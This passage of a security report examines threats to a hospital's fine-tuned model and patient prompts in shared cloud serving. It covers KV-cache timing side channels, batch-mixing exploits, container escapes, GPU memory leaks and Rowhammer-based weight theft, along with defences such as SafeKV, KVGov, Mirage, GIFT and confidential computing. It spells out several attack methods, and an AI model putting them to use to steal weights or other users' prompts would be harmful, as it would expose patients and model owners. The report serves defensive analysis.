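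Researchers detected caching in eight services. Seven of them (Azure, Deep Infra, Fireworks, Lepton, OpenAI, Perplexity and Replicate) shared at least one model's cache among all customers. At OpenAI and Azure, this affected a model that turns text into numbers for searching. The OpenAI and Anthropic chat models shared cached prompts only within a customer's organisation, as both companies' documentation stated. After the researchers reported their findings, at least five providers made changes such as ending sharing between organisations or correcting their documentation. OpenAI closed its leak before the paper came out.

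The audit showed that the leak existed in real services, but not that it was easy to exploit. The difference was clear for prompts of about 1,000 tokens or more and disappeared as prompts got shorter. Gu and colleagues could not reliably detect one extra cached token over the internet, so they could not recover prompts token by token. They think the simulated attacks are unlikely to threaten real services at present, partly because Song and colleagues ran theirs without internet delays. But they accept that known templates may be easier to attack, and clinic letters follow such templates.

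Ending sharing between customers doesn't protect an application's users from each other if they all go through one account. Song and colleagues built a document summariser that sent every user's files to DeepSeek under a single account, as a hospital's web page normally would. A user who already had a copy of a document could tell whether someone else had just uploaded it, with 89% accuracy and a false-positive rate of 5%. Gu and colleagues had found no timing difference at DeepSeek, perhaps because their prompts were much shorter than Song's documents, which were 12,000 to 24,000 tokens long.

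The attacker also has to act before the cached text expires. According to Chu and colleagues, Anthropic keeps it for five minutes and OpenAI for five to ten, but DeepSeek keeps it for hours to days.

### Does a busy server hide the signal?

Most attack experiments used machines with little other traffic. In *Characterizing Contention-Induced Reliability Collapse in KV-Cache Timing Side Channels*, Abu Bakar (2026) measured the gap between cached and uncached times on a live vLLM server that was running an 8-billion-parameter model for real users, then added artificial traffic. The gap fell from 0.78 to 0.21 times the typical spread of those times when two programs sent requests continuously. Adding more programs made no clear further difference.

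A second experiment varied how much of the time other requests overlapped with the attacker's.

| Artificial traffic | AUC | Correct with one comparison | Correct with a majority of nine |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.650 | 69.5% | 89.5% |
| 61% of the time | 0.531 | 52.5% | 56.2% |
| Nearly all the time | 0.574 | 58.4% | 69.9% |

One of the paper's tables gives 60.0% for the last figure, but its formula gives 69.9%. The partial recovery under constant traffic may occur because steady traffic delays all requests by similar amounts, while bursts delay only some.

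With results like these, the receptionist would have trouble identifying the right diagnosis. At an AUC of 0.650, about 35 of the 99 wrong diagnoses would get a faster response than the right one, and at 0.531 about 46 would. The nine-comparison column is of little use to her, because she can't repeat a guess without first clearing her own copy of it from the cache, and that would probably clear the doctor's prompt too.

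But a hospital can't rely on traffic to protect its patients' data. Its server will be quiet at 3 a.m., when doctors still write letters. Its model is also about nine times the size of the experiment's, so each cached token saves more time, although the delays from other users' requests grow too. The same tests on SGLang were inconclusive. Abu Bakar warns against treating contention as a defence. A noisy result in a daytime test would be weak evidence that a shared cache is safe.

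Heavy use also protects prompts by pushing them out of the cache sooner. In Wu and colleagues' simulation, PromptPeek recovered less of each prompt once there were more than about 200 users, each sending 40 requests every three hours.

### When a batch mixes users' data

Batching creates a more direct risk because the server can put one user's data into another user's answer. In 2023, a caching bug showed some ChatGPT users the titles and histories of other people's chats, and OpenAI took the service offline to fix it.

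An attacker can cause the same kind of error deliberately. Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Here is a GIFT*, used a known flaw in older versions of vLLM that lets an attacker run code on the server. They replaced the function that looks up each request's blocks of the KV cache with one that always returned the first request's blocks, so the GPU ran its normal programs on the wrong user's data. When two simulated users told the model their names, Alice and Bob, both got a reply that greeted Alice.

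A tampered model could in principle leak one customer's data to another even if the serving software has no flaw. A model normally processes each request in a batch separately, but a publisher's code could add a step that copies numbers from one request to another. An attacker with a request in the same batch would then see part of someone else's prompt in the answer. Standard architectures built into the serving software avoid this risk, which is another reason for the hospital not to run a publisher's code.

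In these leaks, data passes from one user to another inside a program that is supposed to serve both. This requires no access to leftover GPU memory and no escape from a container, the software partition that keeps customers' programs apart on one machine.

### What the defences cost

The simplest defence against the timing leak is a separate cache for each tenant, so that the server never matches one tenant's prompts against another's. This slows responses because the server has to process shared instructions again for each tenant. Chu and colleagues found that separate caches increased the time to the first token by 8.3–38.9% on a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, and by 118% on the much larger DeepSeek-R1 in long conversations.

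Their alternative, SafeKV, shares only text that seems harmless. It marks every new cache entry as private, then checks it in the background with pattern rules, a small language model and, in uncertain cases, the main model. If the text passes, other users can reuse it. In long conversations on a 235-billion-parameter model, this reduced the delay from 50% to 12%. In over 94% of test periods on average, the attacker could not reliably tell cached sensitive text from uncached text.

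The remaining failures matter for clinic letters because the small model was about 97% accurate on simple examples but only about 50% when the private meaning depended on a long context. SafeKV also monitors for suspicious reuse and makes an entry private again if it finds any, but the paper describes the trigger in opposite ways, as reuse by unusually varied users in one place and by unusually few in another. In the receptionist's case, SafeKV would probably work if it detected the patient's name, because a cache search stops at the first private entry and never reaches the diagnosis.

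KVGov, Addagada's design, separates tenants by changing how the software labels cached blocks. Each label is a hash, a short code computed from the block's tokens and the label before it. KVGov adds a secret value for each tenant, called a salt, to the first one:

h₀ = H(salt, first 16 tokens), then hⱼ = H(hⱼ₋₁, next 16 tokens)

The same text then gets different labels for different tenants, so their prompts never match. vLLM already offers this as an option. Addagada proposes adding the salt only where private text begins, so tenants can still share the instructions before it. For a prompt with 2,000 shared tokens and 119 private ones, this would keep an estimated 93% of the time that caching saves.

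That figure is a calculation, and Addagada tested the defence only in simulation. The simulation treated PromptPeek as an attack on response times, although the real attack uses the order of replies. Separate labels should stop both kinds of attack, since a guess that matches nothing cannot move up the queue. The labels don't work for semantic caches, which search by similarity and need a separate index for each tenant.

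*Mirage* (Yan and Zhang, 2026) keeps the shared cache but hides its effect on response times. It counts how many different continuations users try after the same prompt opening. Once the count passes a limit, it delays replies so that cached text seems as slow as new text, while the GPU moves on to other work. In tests on 500 prompts and three models, this reduced three published attacks to close to the accuracy of random guessing. Separate caches increased the typical time to first token by about 45% on a 14-billion-parameter model, whereas *Mirage* slows only replies to openings that someone seems to be probing.

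Mirage doesn't hide the first few guesses, which is a weakness when there are few possible answers. If it allowed ten guesses, the receptionist would have a 10% chance of testing the right diagnosis, or a higher chance if she started with common diseases. Mirage would also have to distinguish the template alone, which doctors complete in hundreds of legitimate ways, from the template with one patient's name.

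Shi and colleagues built GIFT to keep different users' data from getting mixed up in a batch. It encrypts each user's data with a separate key before the serving software handles it. A small trusted program decrypts the data for the GPU, records which user owns each region of GPU memory, and blocks any operation that would combine two users' data. A version that uses a trusted execution environment (TEE) also protects against the cloud operator. The researchers exclude side channels, so GIFT does not defend against timing attacks.

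| Defence | Protection | Main gap | Cost in tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate caches | No timing leak between tenants | People within one tenant | First token 8–39% later on a 70-billion-parameter model |
| SafeKV | No sharing of text it recognises as private | Private text it misses | First token 12% later, against 50% for separate caches |
| KVGov | No matches between tenants | Semantic caches | Not measured; an estimated 7% of caching's benefit if the salt starts at the private text |
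| Mirage | Hides matches after repeated guesses | The first guesses | Delays only for openings under suspicion |
| GIFT | No mixing of users' data on the GPU | Timing leaks | 4–10.7% fewer tokens per second |

The best choice for the hospital is a separate cache for each member of staff, rather than one for the whole organisation. The large delays from separating caches occur in services where many customers' prompts share long openings. With a 300-token template, a doctor with an empty cache would wait about 135 milliseconds longer for the first token, and later letters would be as fast as before. If the hospital uses an outside API that shares a cache within each account, it can open separate accounts for groups of staff with different permissions.

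### What reaches the weights and the training letters

The timing leak exposes prompts but not weights or the letters used for fine-tuning, because the cache holds only text that the model has recently processed while serving users. A training letter would be at risk only if a person or a retrieval system added it to a prompt.

Response times can reveal a little about a model's design. Gu and colleagues used them to show that OpenAI's text-search model could reuse the start of a prompt when the ending changed. Such reuse requires each token's results to depend only on earlier tokens, so they learned the model's type of architecture, which OpenAI had not published. The architecture of the hospital's model is already public, so an attacker would learn nothing new from this.

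Serving many adapters at once creates a more serious risk to the training data. Each request carries a label identifying the adapter to use. If the software accepts that label from the user without checking it, or applies the wrong adapter to one row of a batch, the user gets an answer from someone else's model. A single mistake might reveal little, but a user who could repeat it would have the same access to the hospital's adapter as a member of staff.

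GIFT would not necessarily detect this, because it gives all model weights a common label instead of recording which customer owns each adapter. The server should therefore choose the adapter from the user's login and ignore any adapter name in the request. It should also include the adapter in the cache's labels, so that results computed with one adapter are never used in another's answers. The hospital can avoid sharing with other customers by running its own copy of the base model, which uses more GPU memory.

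Stolen weights could also make prompts easier to steal. Both laboratory attacks on prompts used a language model to suggest the next token, and they needed far fewer guesses when the model predicted the text well. In one of Wu and colleagues' examples, PromptPeek needed 4,093 requests to find a single token without background knowledge, and 24 with it. A thief with the hospital's adapter would have a model trained to predict its doctors' letters, and so could need fewer guesses.

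## Failures of isolation on shared GPUs and cloud platforms

Timing leaks and mixed-up batches happen inside one program that serves several users. Cloud platforms also let different tenants run their own programs on shared machines, and use several layers to keep them apart. Permissions determine which accounts may read which files. Containers give each program its own view of the files and network, but all the containers on a machine share its operating system. A virtual machine has its own operating system, so an attacker who breaks out of a container running inside a virtual machine is still confined to that virtual machine. On the GPU, the driver gives each program separate memory addresses, and administrators can split some GPUs into partitions. The system should also clear memory before another program uses it.

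### ModeLeak: a deployed model that could copy the others

Unit 42's *ModeLeak*, published in 2024 by researchers at the security company Palo Alto Networks, describes an attack on Vertex AI, Google's platform for training and serving models. The attacker starts by putting a doctored model on a public site and waits for someone at the victim organisation to deploy it. The researchers tried this in a test project of their own:

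1. They exported an ordinary model from Vertex AI. Its settings named a container image, which is a package holding the program that runs the model. They substituted an image that gave them a remote command line, then imported and deployed the model.
2. Their program ran under a service account, an identity for software instead of a person. This account could read many things but could not create, change or delete anything.
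3. With read access, they listed the project's other deployments and got login details for the groups of machines running them. They then used the account's credentials to download the container image of every deployed model.
4. For fine-tuned language models, Vertex AI had greyed out the export button. But the platform kept copies of deployed models in storage that the same service account could read, and the researchers copied the adapters from there.

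If the hospital had deployed such a model next to its own, the attacker could have taken both the general adapter and the psychiatric one. Giving each group of staff its own adapter would not have prevented this, because the service account could read them all. The attacker could also have run the adapters immediately, since the hospital's base model is public.

Unit 42 showed theft between models in one customer's project, not between customers. Any insider at the hospital with permission to deploy a model could have used the same method to copy adapters they had no permission to open. Unit 42 recommends giving very few people that permission and keeping test projects separate from live ones.

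The researchers also found that anyone with permission to start a custom training job could read all the storage and database tables in a project. At the hospital, those could include the training letters. Google has fixed both flaws.

A flaw that Unit 42 reported in 2026 crossed the boundary between customers. Google's Vertex AI SDK chose a default storage location with a name based on the customer's project ID and region, and did not check who owned it. An attacker could create storage under that name first, receive the victim's model and replace it with a malicious one before the victim deployed it. The attacker would therefore have the weights before any malicious code ran. The attack required only a Google Cloud project and the victim's project ID, which is often public, according to The Hacker News' *Google Vertex AI SDK Flaw Let Attackers Hijack Model Uploads* (2026). Customers who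 named their own storage location were not exposed. Google fixed the flaw in version 1.148.0, and Unit 42 saw no sign that criminals had used it.

### Model files that run code

Many models are in practice code, as the security company Wiz points out. For example, many PyTorch models use Python's pickle format, which stores instructions for rebuilding a program's data. Those instructions can include any command, and the computer runs them when it loads the file. Ordinary cloud services run untrusted programs too, but their customers know that they are uploading programs. A model looks like data, so people download models from strangers and load them next to confidential files.

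In 2024 Wiz tested the isolation between customers on Hugging Face, which lets users upload a model and run it on the company's machines. The researchers altered a copy of GPT-2, uploaded it as a private model and requested a prediction, which gave them a command line inside Hugging Face's service. They could then query the cloud's metadata service, which gives a machine its credentials, and they used those credentials to list all the containers in the cluster and obtain passwords and keys. Wiz says this could have given access to other customers' private models. It recommended blocking containers from the metadata service, and Hugging Face says it has resolved all related issues.

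Hugging Face's scanner flagged dangerous pickle files, but the platform still ran them because many users depended on the format. The alternative, safetensors, holds only numbers and a description of their layout, so the hospital should insist on this format for any model it downloads. Safetensors would not have stopped ModeLeak, however, because the malicious code was in the container image, not the weights.

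Criminals use malicious model files. Rapid7's *From .pth to p0wned* describes PyTorch files on Hugging Face that install remote-access software when someone loads them. Counts of such files can exaggerate the problem, because security researchers upload some as tests. According to *Some Models Pose Security Risk*, about 20% of the models flagged in one investigation opened a remote command line, but many of the flagged models seemed to come from a South Korean research network. These files endanger whoever loads them, but they endanger other tenants only if the platform's isolation also fails.

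### Breaking out of a container

Replicate, another company that runs customers' models, packages each model as a container. Wiz's *The risk in malicious AI models* describes how researchers uploaded a malicious container in early 2024 and gained full control inside it, but could not easily break out. However, the container shared its network connection with a trusted helper program that was already logged in to a central queue of customers' requests. The helper's traffic was unencrypted, so the researchers could insert their own commands into it. Using a second account of their own as the victim, they diverted a prompt and its answer to their server and showed that they could change the answer.

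Replicate knew that this traffic needed encryption but thought network isolation gave it more time, according to its *Shared network vulnerability disclosure*. It had missed that the two containers shared a network. Within 24 hours of speaking to Wiz, the company removed the privileges that let model containers tamper with network traffic. It encrypted the traffic later that month and found no evidence that anyone else had used the flaw.

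Wiz's researchers later reached the same queue through the NVIDIA Container Toolkit, the software that lets containers use NVIDIA GPUs. The toolkit makes folders available inside a container, and it checked all their locations before connecting any of them. In *Breaking Out Of The AI Cage*, Ben-Sasson and Riancho (2025) describe building a container in which connecting one folder redirected the next to the host machine's entire file system.

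On Replicate's host, researchers found the queue's password, so encrypting the queue's traffic no longer protected it. On a host belonging to the cloud company DigitalOcean, they found credentials for a cluster of more than 700 machines, which exposed customers' passwords, source code and models. NVIDIA fixed the Container Toolkit flaw, CVE-2024-0132, in version 1.16.2.

The toolkit had another flaw, CVE-2025-23266, that was even easier to exploit. Wiz's *NVIDIAScape* explains that the toolkit runs a highly privileged helper on the host whenever it starts a container. The helper accepted settings from the container image, including one that tells Linux to load extra code into a program. An attacker could put malicious code in an image, name it in that setting and gain full control of the host. The attack required only the malicious code and a three-line build file. Wiz reported the flaw in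 May 2025, and NVIDIA published a security bulletin two months later. Version 1.17.8 of the toolkit fixes it.

The CVE Program's *CVE-2025-23266* (2025), the official record of the flaw, includes a CISA assessment that lists no known exploitation. CISA made the assessment on 18 July 2025, a day after Wiz published the details, so it provides little evidence of what attackers did later.

Wiz concludes that containers are not a strong barrier and that platforms should add virtual machines. If each tenant has its own virtual machine, someone who escapes from a container controls only that tenant's machine, unless they also find a flaw in the hypervisor.

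### Data left in memory

Some manufacturers' GPUs did not clear their small, fast working memory between programs. Trail of Bits' *LeftoverLocals* (2024) shows that another program on the same GPU could read what the previous program left there, even from a different container. The attacker needed only permission to run GPU programs, and the code to read the memory can be less than ten lines.

On an AMD graphics card running a 7-billion-parameter model, the leak was about 181 megabytes per query. It included fragments of the weights that were too small to copy the model but large enough to identify the public model being used. The researchers then found the roughly 4 kilobytes of numbers that enter the model's final layer and multiplied them by the public model's final-layer weights to work out each token of the answer. They recovered another user's chat with only a few wrong or missing words.

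Fine-tuning would not necessarily prevent this attack. If the hospital's adapter leaves the final layer unchanged, an attacker could use the public version of that layer to read the model's answers to doctors. However, the researchers modified the serving program for their demonstration, replacing one of its calculation routines with a more conventional one.

The leak affected GPUs from AMD, Apple, Qualcomm and Imagination. NVIDIA said its devices were not affected, so the leak would probably not have exposed a hospital that rented NVIDIA hardware. Imagination released a fix, Qualcomm and Apple had patched some devices by January 2024, and AMD was still working on a fix. Users could also change every GPU program to clear the memory when it finished, but that is difficult when the programs are inside libraries written by others.

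Prompts can also remain in the host computer's main memory. *The Illusion of Local Privacy* (2026) tested consumer serving software with a 9-billion-parameter model that ran partly on a GPU. After a few requests, all 16 marked test prompts were recoverable from main memory. In a test, software that clears such data greatly reduced what remained and barely affected speed, but prompts from 11 of 12 previous tenants were still recoverable.

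Reading them requires a snapshot of the host's memory. A tenant can't normally take one, but an attacker who has escaped from a container and controls the host can. The hospital would therefore have to assume that an escape exposed earlier prompts as well as those in use at the time.

### Rowhammer: from damaged weights to stolen ones

Memory chips store each bit as an electric charge in rows of cells. Accessing one row repeatedly and very rapidly can make charge leak from neighbouring rows until a bit flips from 0 to 1 or back, an effect called Rowhammer. *GPUHammer* (Lin, Qu and Saileshwar, 2025) was the first to show it on a discrete graphics card, NVIDIA's RTX A6000. The attacker in the paper can run ordinary GPU programs on a card the victim also uses.

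GPUHammer flipped only eight bits across the four sections of memory tested, but one flip can be enough to ruin a model. In the common 16-bit format, a weight of 0.37 becomes about 24,000 if the top bit of its exponent flips. A single flip cut the accuracy of five image-recognition models by 56–80%. GPUHammer damages weights without reading them, so it could introduce errors into a patient's letter but would not expose the letter's contents.

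*GPUBreach* (Lin, Yan and colleagues, 2026) shows how an attacker can use the same effect to read other programs' memory. The GPU keeps a page table for each program, listing the physical memory the program may use. The attacker first fills the GPU's memory in a pattern that makes the driver place part of the attacker's page table on a weak bit. Flipping that bit redirects an entry to another part of the table, which the attacker can then edit to reach any address on the GPU.

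Finding each usable bit took about three hours, but the attack itself took 17 seconds on average. The researchers then copied about 16 gigabytes of weights from a running 7-billion-parameter model in about a minute and a half. At that speed, copying the hospital's model, compressed to 4 bits per weight, would take just over three minutes, and copying a 400-megabyte adapter would take about two seconds. The attacker would first have to find the adapter, but common serving software places weights in a predictable order, according to *CloakLM* (2026). GPUBreach can also take control of the host computer.

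NVIDIA recommends error-correcting code (ECC), which stores extra bits to detect and repair memory errors. It uses 6.25% of the memory on these cards and slows them by up to 10%. *GPUBreach* found two cloud providers that left it off by default. ECC stops the GPUHammer and GPUBreach attacks by repairing the single bits they flip, but *GPUThor* (Lin, Qu and colleagues, 2026) found a way past it by accessing the rows next to the target more intensively.

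| Attack | Bit flips per gigabyte on an A6000, ECC off | What the attacker gains | Works with ECC on? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPUHammer | 16 | Damage to another user's weights | No |
| GPUBreach | 45 | Access to all GPU memory, then the host | No |
| GPUThor | 114,488 | Access to all GPU memory, then the host | Yes |

ECC on these cards corrects one flipped bit in a 16-byte block and detects two. Three flipped bits can cause it to change the wrong bit without reporting an error. Even after ECC detects an error, the GPU keeps running for about 10 milliseconds, which is long enough for an attacker to use the altered page table. GPUThor reports an attack with ECC on that took four days to prepare and less than two minutes to run. The test machine had only one user, so the paper does not show theft of another tenant's weights with ECC on.

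These attacks depend heavily on the type of memory. GPUThor worked on four older NVIDIA workstation cards but caused no bit flips on the newer cards tested, or on those with high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the type in most datacentre GPUs. The hospital's full-size model would probably run on GPUs with HBM. But if the hospital compressed the model to 35 gigabytes to save money, it could fit on a single 48-gigabyte A6000, which is vulnerable.

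Whether GPUBreach works also depends on how the GPU is shared. The attack works when programs take turns on the GPU or run together through NVIDIA's Multi-Process Service, but not when virtual machines take turns on one GPU, because that arrangement disables a memory feature the attack needs. The GPUBreach paper does not test Multi-Instance GPU, which divides the hardware into partitions.

### Why API controls would not have helped

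Almost all of these attacks would bypass the hospital's login page, rate limits and output filter, because they work without sending requests to its model. ModeLeak copied adapters from storage, the container escapes gave access to the host's files, and GPUBreach read weights directly from GPU memory. The API's log would show nothing unusual. At Replicate, the attacker could intercept requests that had already passed the login check.

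Damage to weights is a partial exception because it shows in the model's answers. If GPUHammer ruined the hospital's model, a doctor would probably notice, and software could detect the damage sooner by regularly testing the model on a fixed set of questions.

These cases are good evidence that protecting only the API leaves serious gaps. They are weaker evidence about how often other tenants steal models, because researchers carried out every successful cross-tenant attack described here.

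### Shared containers, virtual machines or dedicated hardware

A hospital can pay for more separation from other tenants. This table assumes that the virtual machine has whole GPUs to itself.

| Arrangement | What it prevents | What can still go wrong | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared containers | Ordinary access to other tenants' files | Container escapes; attacks through shared GPU memory | Lowest, because tenants share GPUs |
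| One virtual machine per tenant | Container escapes that reach other tenants; attacks on GPU memory in use | Hypervisor flaws; errors in cloud permissions | The tenant pays for idle GPUs |
| Dedicated machines | The above, plus attacks by other tenants on the same host | Errors in cloud permissions; malicious models the tenant deploys itself | The tenant also pays for the rest of an idle machine |

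Using whole GPUs would add little to the hospital's daytime costs, because its model leaves hardly any room for another tenant. At 16 bits per weight, the model fills 140 of the 160 gigabytes on two 80-gigabyte GPUs, and the KV cache needs some of the rest. But the hospital also pays for the GPUs at night, and if staff use the model for ten hours a day, the GPUs are idle 58% of the time. Sharing would save much more if the hospital used a small model, or a service that runs many customers' adapters on one base model.

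A dedicated machine can cost far more than a virtual machine with whole GPUs. If the provider's machines have eight GPUs each, a hospital that needs two would have to rent all eight. The main benefit would be protection against hypervisor flaws, so the virtual machine seems the better choice unless the hospital can use the other six GPUs. The provider still has to clear each GPU's memory before assigning it to another customer.

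None of these arrangements would have stopped ModeLeak, because the malicious model and the stolen adapters belonged to the same customer. The hospital can reduce that risk cheaply by keeping the psychiatric adapter in a separate cloud project, with its own service account and short list of people who may deploy models. Even dedicated machines remain under the cloud operator's control and often share storage and network equipment with other tenants.

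## How confidential computing keeps the cloud operator out

Confidential computing is meant to let a cloud company's staff run a machine without being able to read what is inside it.

### Could cloud staff take a customer's weights?

Anthropic runs its models partly on machines owned by Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Oliver Habryka, who heads the non-profit Lightcone Infrastructure, argues that senior data-centre staff at these companies could copy the weights. They can walk up to the machines and probably log in to accounts on them, and an executive's support would help them get around supervision. He thinks that a moderately skilled team with unlimited access to a typical rack could read the weights while they were in use. If so, Anthropic is less well protected than its published security standard implies.

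Two Anthropic employees disagreed. One believed that the standard covers people who have physical access to the machines but no authorised access to weights, and that Anthropic is well protected against them, though this employee did not know all the details of how the company had vetted its partners. The other replied that standing near a server does not give anyone access to its contents, and gave Amazon's AWS as an example.

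AWS builds its servers on the Nitro System, which combines custom hardware with a small hypervisor. According to AWS, nobody can log in to the host, read a virtual machine's memory or read a customer's encrypted disks. Maintenance engineers can use only a limited set of logged commands, none of which gives access to customer data. AWSInsider (2024) quotes the company making the same promise about data that customers send to GPUs. The restrictions are also part of the service terms, according to slides from AWS (2026).

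In late 2022 AWS hired the British security firm NCC Group to review the design of its Nitro System, according to Redford (2023) in *Public Report*. In *AWS Nitro System gets independent affirmation of its confidential compute capabilities*, AWS vice-president Liguori quotes NCC Group's finding of "no gaps" in the system "as a matter of design". NCC Group says it reviewed the design of the administrative commands and the processes for building and managing them. The review is therefore good evidence that the design gives an employee at a keyboard no route to customer data, but it provides little evidence about an employee who opens the server and attaches a probe. To prevent that, AWS controls who gets through the perimeter and into the building, according to its *Nitro System security in context*.

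The two sides are partly arguing about different attackers. Nitro protects well against a technician or executive who misuses the company's ordinary tools, but not against the team Habryka describes, which has equipment, time and a manager's permission. He has not shown that anyone has carried out such an attack, and few people would go to that much trouble for a hospital's letters, so a curious technician is a more realistic threat to the hospital.

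The hospital would still rely on Amazon's assurances, a contract and a 2023 review. Pattern Labs and Anthropic note that outsiders find it hard to verify how a cloud company restricts its staff. Attestation lets a customer get evidence from the hardware before handing over any secrets.

### A protected deployment, step by step

Suppose the hospital rents a machine whose CPU and GPU both support trusted execution environments (TEEs). Its base model is public, so only the adapter has to be secret. The deployment would go like this:

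1. The hospital encrypts the adapter on its own premises and uploads it. The operator sees a file of random-looking bytes, its size and the time of the upload. It could keep a copy in case someone later breaks the encryption or steals the key.
2. The operator starts a confidential virtual machine. The CPU encrypts this machine's memory with a key that the hypervisor never receives. The operator can still read the program image it loads, so that image should be a general-purpose model loader with no secrets in it.
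3. The hardware measures the code, which means that it computes a hash of the software as it starts. Changing a single byte changes the hash. The operator can see the hash and could start a different program, but could not give that program the approved hash.
4. The CPU and GPU attest to what they are running by signing reports. The GPU signs with a private key that the manufacturer fuses into the chip and never exposes to software, according to NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down*. A verifier compares the reports with a list of known good values. The operator may see the reports but can't forge them.
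5. The hospital's key service releases the key. The report from step 4 contains a new public key, whose private half exists only inside the TEE. The service checks the report, encrypts the adapter's key with that public key and sends it back. The operator passes on a message it can't open.
6. The program decrypts the adapter inside the TEE and sends it to the GPU over an encrypted connection. The operator sees how much data passes and when. The slides for *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, a 2026 security study of NVIDIA's system, show that it can also read some information about the queue of commands between the CPU and GPU, though not the commands themselves.
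7. The hospital's web server checks the attestation report, then encrypts each doctor's request so that only the TEE can read it. The reply comes back the same way. The operator sees when each request arrives, how long it is and how long the reply takes.

The program can download the base model unencrypted, but it should verify the file's checksum in case the operator has substituted an altered copy. Confidential computing does not prevent the operator from switching the machine off.

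The last step is easy to get wrong. Many services encrypt a request only as far as the provider's front-end server, which decrypts it and forwards it to the model. The weights would then be safe from the operator, but everything the doctors type would be readable on that server.

The choice of key service matters just as much. If the hospital uses the cloud company's service, someone who steals the hospital's cloud administrator account can edit the access policy to give themselves the key. Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe two alternatives. One is to run the key service inside the TEE, so that the key never leaves it, but some TEEs have no storage that survives a restart. The other is to run a key server on the model owner's own machine. This server needs a secure connection to the cloud and code that checks attestation reports correctly, which is difficult to write.

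The hospital's best option seems to be a server on its own premises. The hospital needs the key only when the model starts, so it could keep the server offline the rest of the time. But if the model crashes at 3 a.m., someone has to reconnect the server before doctors can use the model again.

This arrangement also restricts the hospital's own engineers. The server gives the key only to an approved program, so no engineer has to hold it. If an engineer adds an export command to the program, its hash changes and the server withholds the key. Anyone who can edit the list of approved hashes could get around this, so the hospital should require two people to approve each change. AWS's *Isolate data from your own operators* describes a similar option on Nitro, where customers can build attestable machine images that keep out their own staff.

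### Two ways to include the GPU

A trusted execution environment (TEE) must cover the GPU as well as the CPU, because the GPU does most of the computation and needs unencrypted weights to do it. Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe two ways to extend the TEE to the GPU.

The first approach is to use a GPU with its own TEE. NVIDIA's recent datacentre GPUs have one that works with the CPU's TEE. According to NVIDIA, its driver runs inside the CPU's TEE and moves data through a "bounce buffer", an area of ordinary memory that the host can read. The driver encrypts the data before putting it there, and the GPU decrypts it on arrival. In a stricter version of this approach, the CPU would pass along data that only the GPU could decrypt.

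The second way is to attach an ordinary GPU to the CPU's TEE. Hardware rules can block every other program from reaching the GPU, or designers can treat the whole virtual machine as the TEE. This works with GPUs that have no confidential mode, but weights and prompts cross from CPU to GPU unencrypted. Pattern Labs and Anthropic say this approach is not completely secure.

NVIDIA introduced confidential mode in its Hopper GPUs, such as the H100, and extended it in its Blackwell GPUs, such as the B200. PCIe connects the CPU to the GPU, and NVLink is the fast connection between GPUs.

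| | Hopper | Blackwell |
|---|---|---|
| PCIe | Encrypted | Encrypted, with a faster method on compatible CPUs |
| NVLink | Not encrypted in the eight-GPU mode | Encrypted |
| The GPU's main memory | Not encrypted; firewalls block outside access | Reportedly encrypted |

The first two rows match NVIDIA's white paper, *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025). The last row is less certain. *Confidential LLM Inference* (Chrapek, Copik and colleagues, 2025) states that H100s leave their main memory unencrypted and that Blackwell's B100 encrypts it. The white paper mentions keys for "GPU memories" but never clearly says that the B100 or B200 encrypts this memory. NVIDIA's release notes do say that another Blackwell server card, the RTX PRO 6000 Server Edition, encrypts its traffic to external memory.

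Even unencrypted GPU memory can be protected from a technician trying to read it from the host. Red Hat's *Enhancing AI inference security with confidential computing* (2025) describes a protected region of GPU memory behind hardware firewalls that block the host's operating system and the cloud's administrators. Servers also have a small management computer through which technicians can normally control the whole machine remotely. In confidential mode, the GPU gives this computer only basic information about the card's health, according to Nertney and Mandakolathur. They say the design is not meant to stop "sophisticated physical attacks", so it does not settle Habryka's argument either.

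Someone with physical access could also intercept the unencrypted NVLink traffic between Hopper GPUs, as a reply in the NVIDIA developer forum thread *Security issues in Protected PCIe mode* confirms. The reply adds that the equipment to decode NVLink is probably hard to get because the technology is proprietary.

These details affect which GPUs the hospital should rent. Its uncompressed model needs two H100s, but the white paper lists only two confidential modes for Hopper, one with a single GPU and one with all eight GPUs in a server. The hospital would have to compress the model to fit on one H100, or rent eight and accept unencrypted NVLink traffic. A single B200 would avoid both problems. Its 183 gigabytes of usable memory can hold the uncompressed 140-gigabyte model, the adapter and about 40 gigabytes of KV cache, and one GPU sends no data over NVLink.

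Larger models need many GPUs, and NVIDIA's newest systems extend the protected area to a whole rack. NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* describes a system with 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs in a single security domain.

### What the protection costs in speed

Measurements of how much confidential computing slows a model range from almost nothing to more than a third. Chrapek and colleagues rented an H100 from Microsoft's cloud and served the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 using vLLM, with and without confidential mode. Confidential mode reduced the number of tokens the server produced per second by 4.4–7.5%, with the smallest loss for large batches and long inputs.

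Wang, Waqas and Smith (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX*, found a larger effect on Google's cloud. At a fixed rate of requests, confidential mode increased the time to the first token by 21.8% for the 7-billion-parameter Mistral model and 27.8% for a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model. It reduced throughput by 15.0% and 17.5% respectively, which they report as gaps of 17.7% and 21.1% because they divided by the lower, confidential figure. The Qwen model also reached its maximum throughput at about 32 simultaneous requests instead of 40, so a hospital that tested only at quiet times could rent too little capacity. They did not investigate the causes.

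NVIDIA's headline figure for newer hardware is 98% of normal performance. In its test of a 397-billion-parameter Qwen model on a B300 server, throughput fell by 1.0–7.5%, depending on the number of users and prompt length, so 98% is closer to the best case than to the average.

Asad and Grunseid (2026), who work for the company Confidential.ai, explain why the results vary so much in their paper *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*. They compared runs on a single machine with eight B200s, changing only whether confidential mode was on. One test, which ran a compressed 72-billion-parameter Qwen model on one GPU, closely resembles the hospital's case. The performance loss was within measurement noise for 1 to 32 simultaneous requests. Over ten mixes of prompt and answer length, the median loss was 1.2% and the worst was 6.5%.

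| Test | Model | Hardware | Throughput lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chrapek and colleagues | Llama 2, 7 billion | One H100 | 4–8% |
| Wang and colleagues | Mistral, 7 billion | One H100 | 15% |
| Wang and colleagues | Qwen3, 30 billion | One H100 | 17.5% |
| NVIDIA | Qwen3.5, 397 billion | B300 server | 1–7.5% |
| Asad and Grunseid, modified software | Qwen2.5, 72 billion | One B200 | About 1% |
| Asad and Grunseid, standard software | Qwen3, 8 billion | One B200 | 34–39% |

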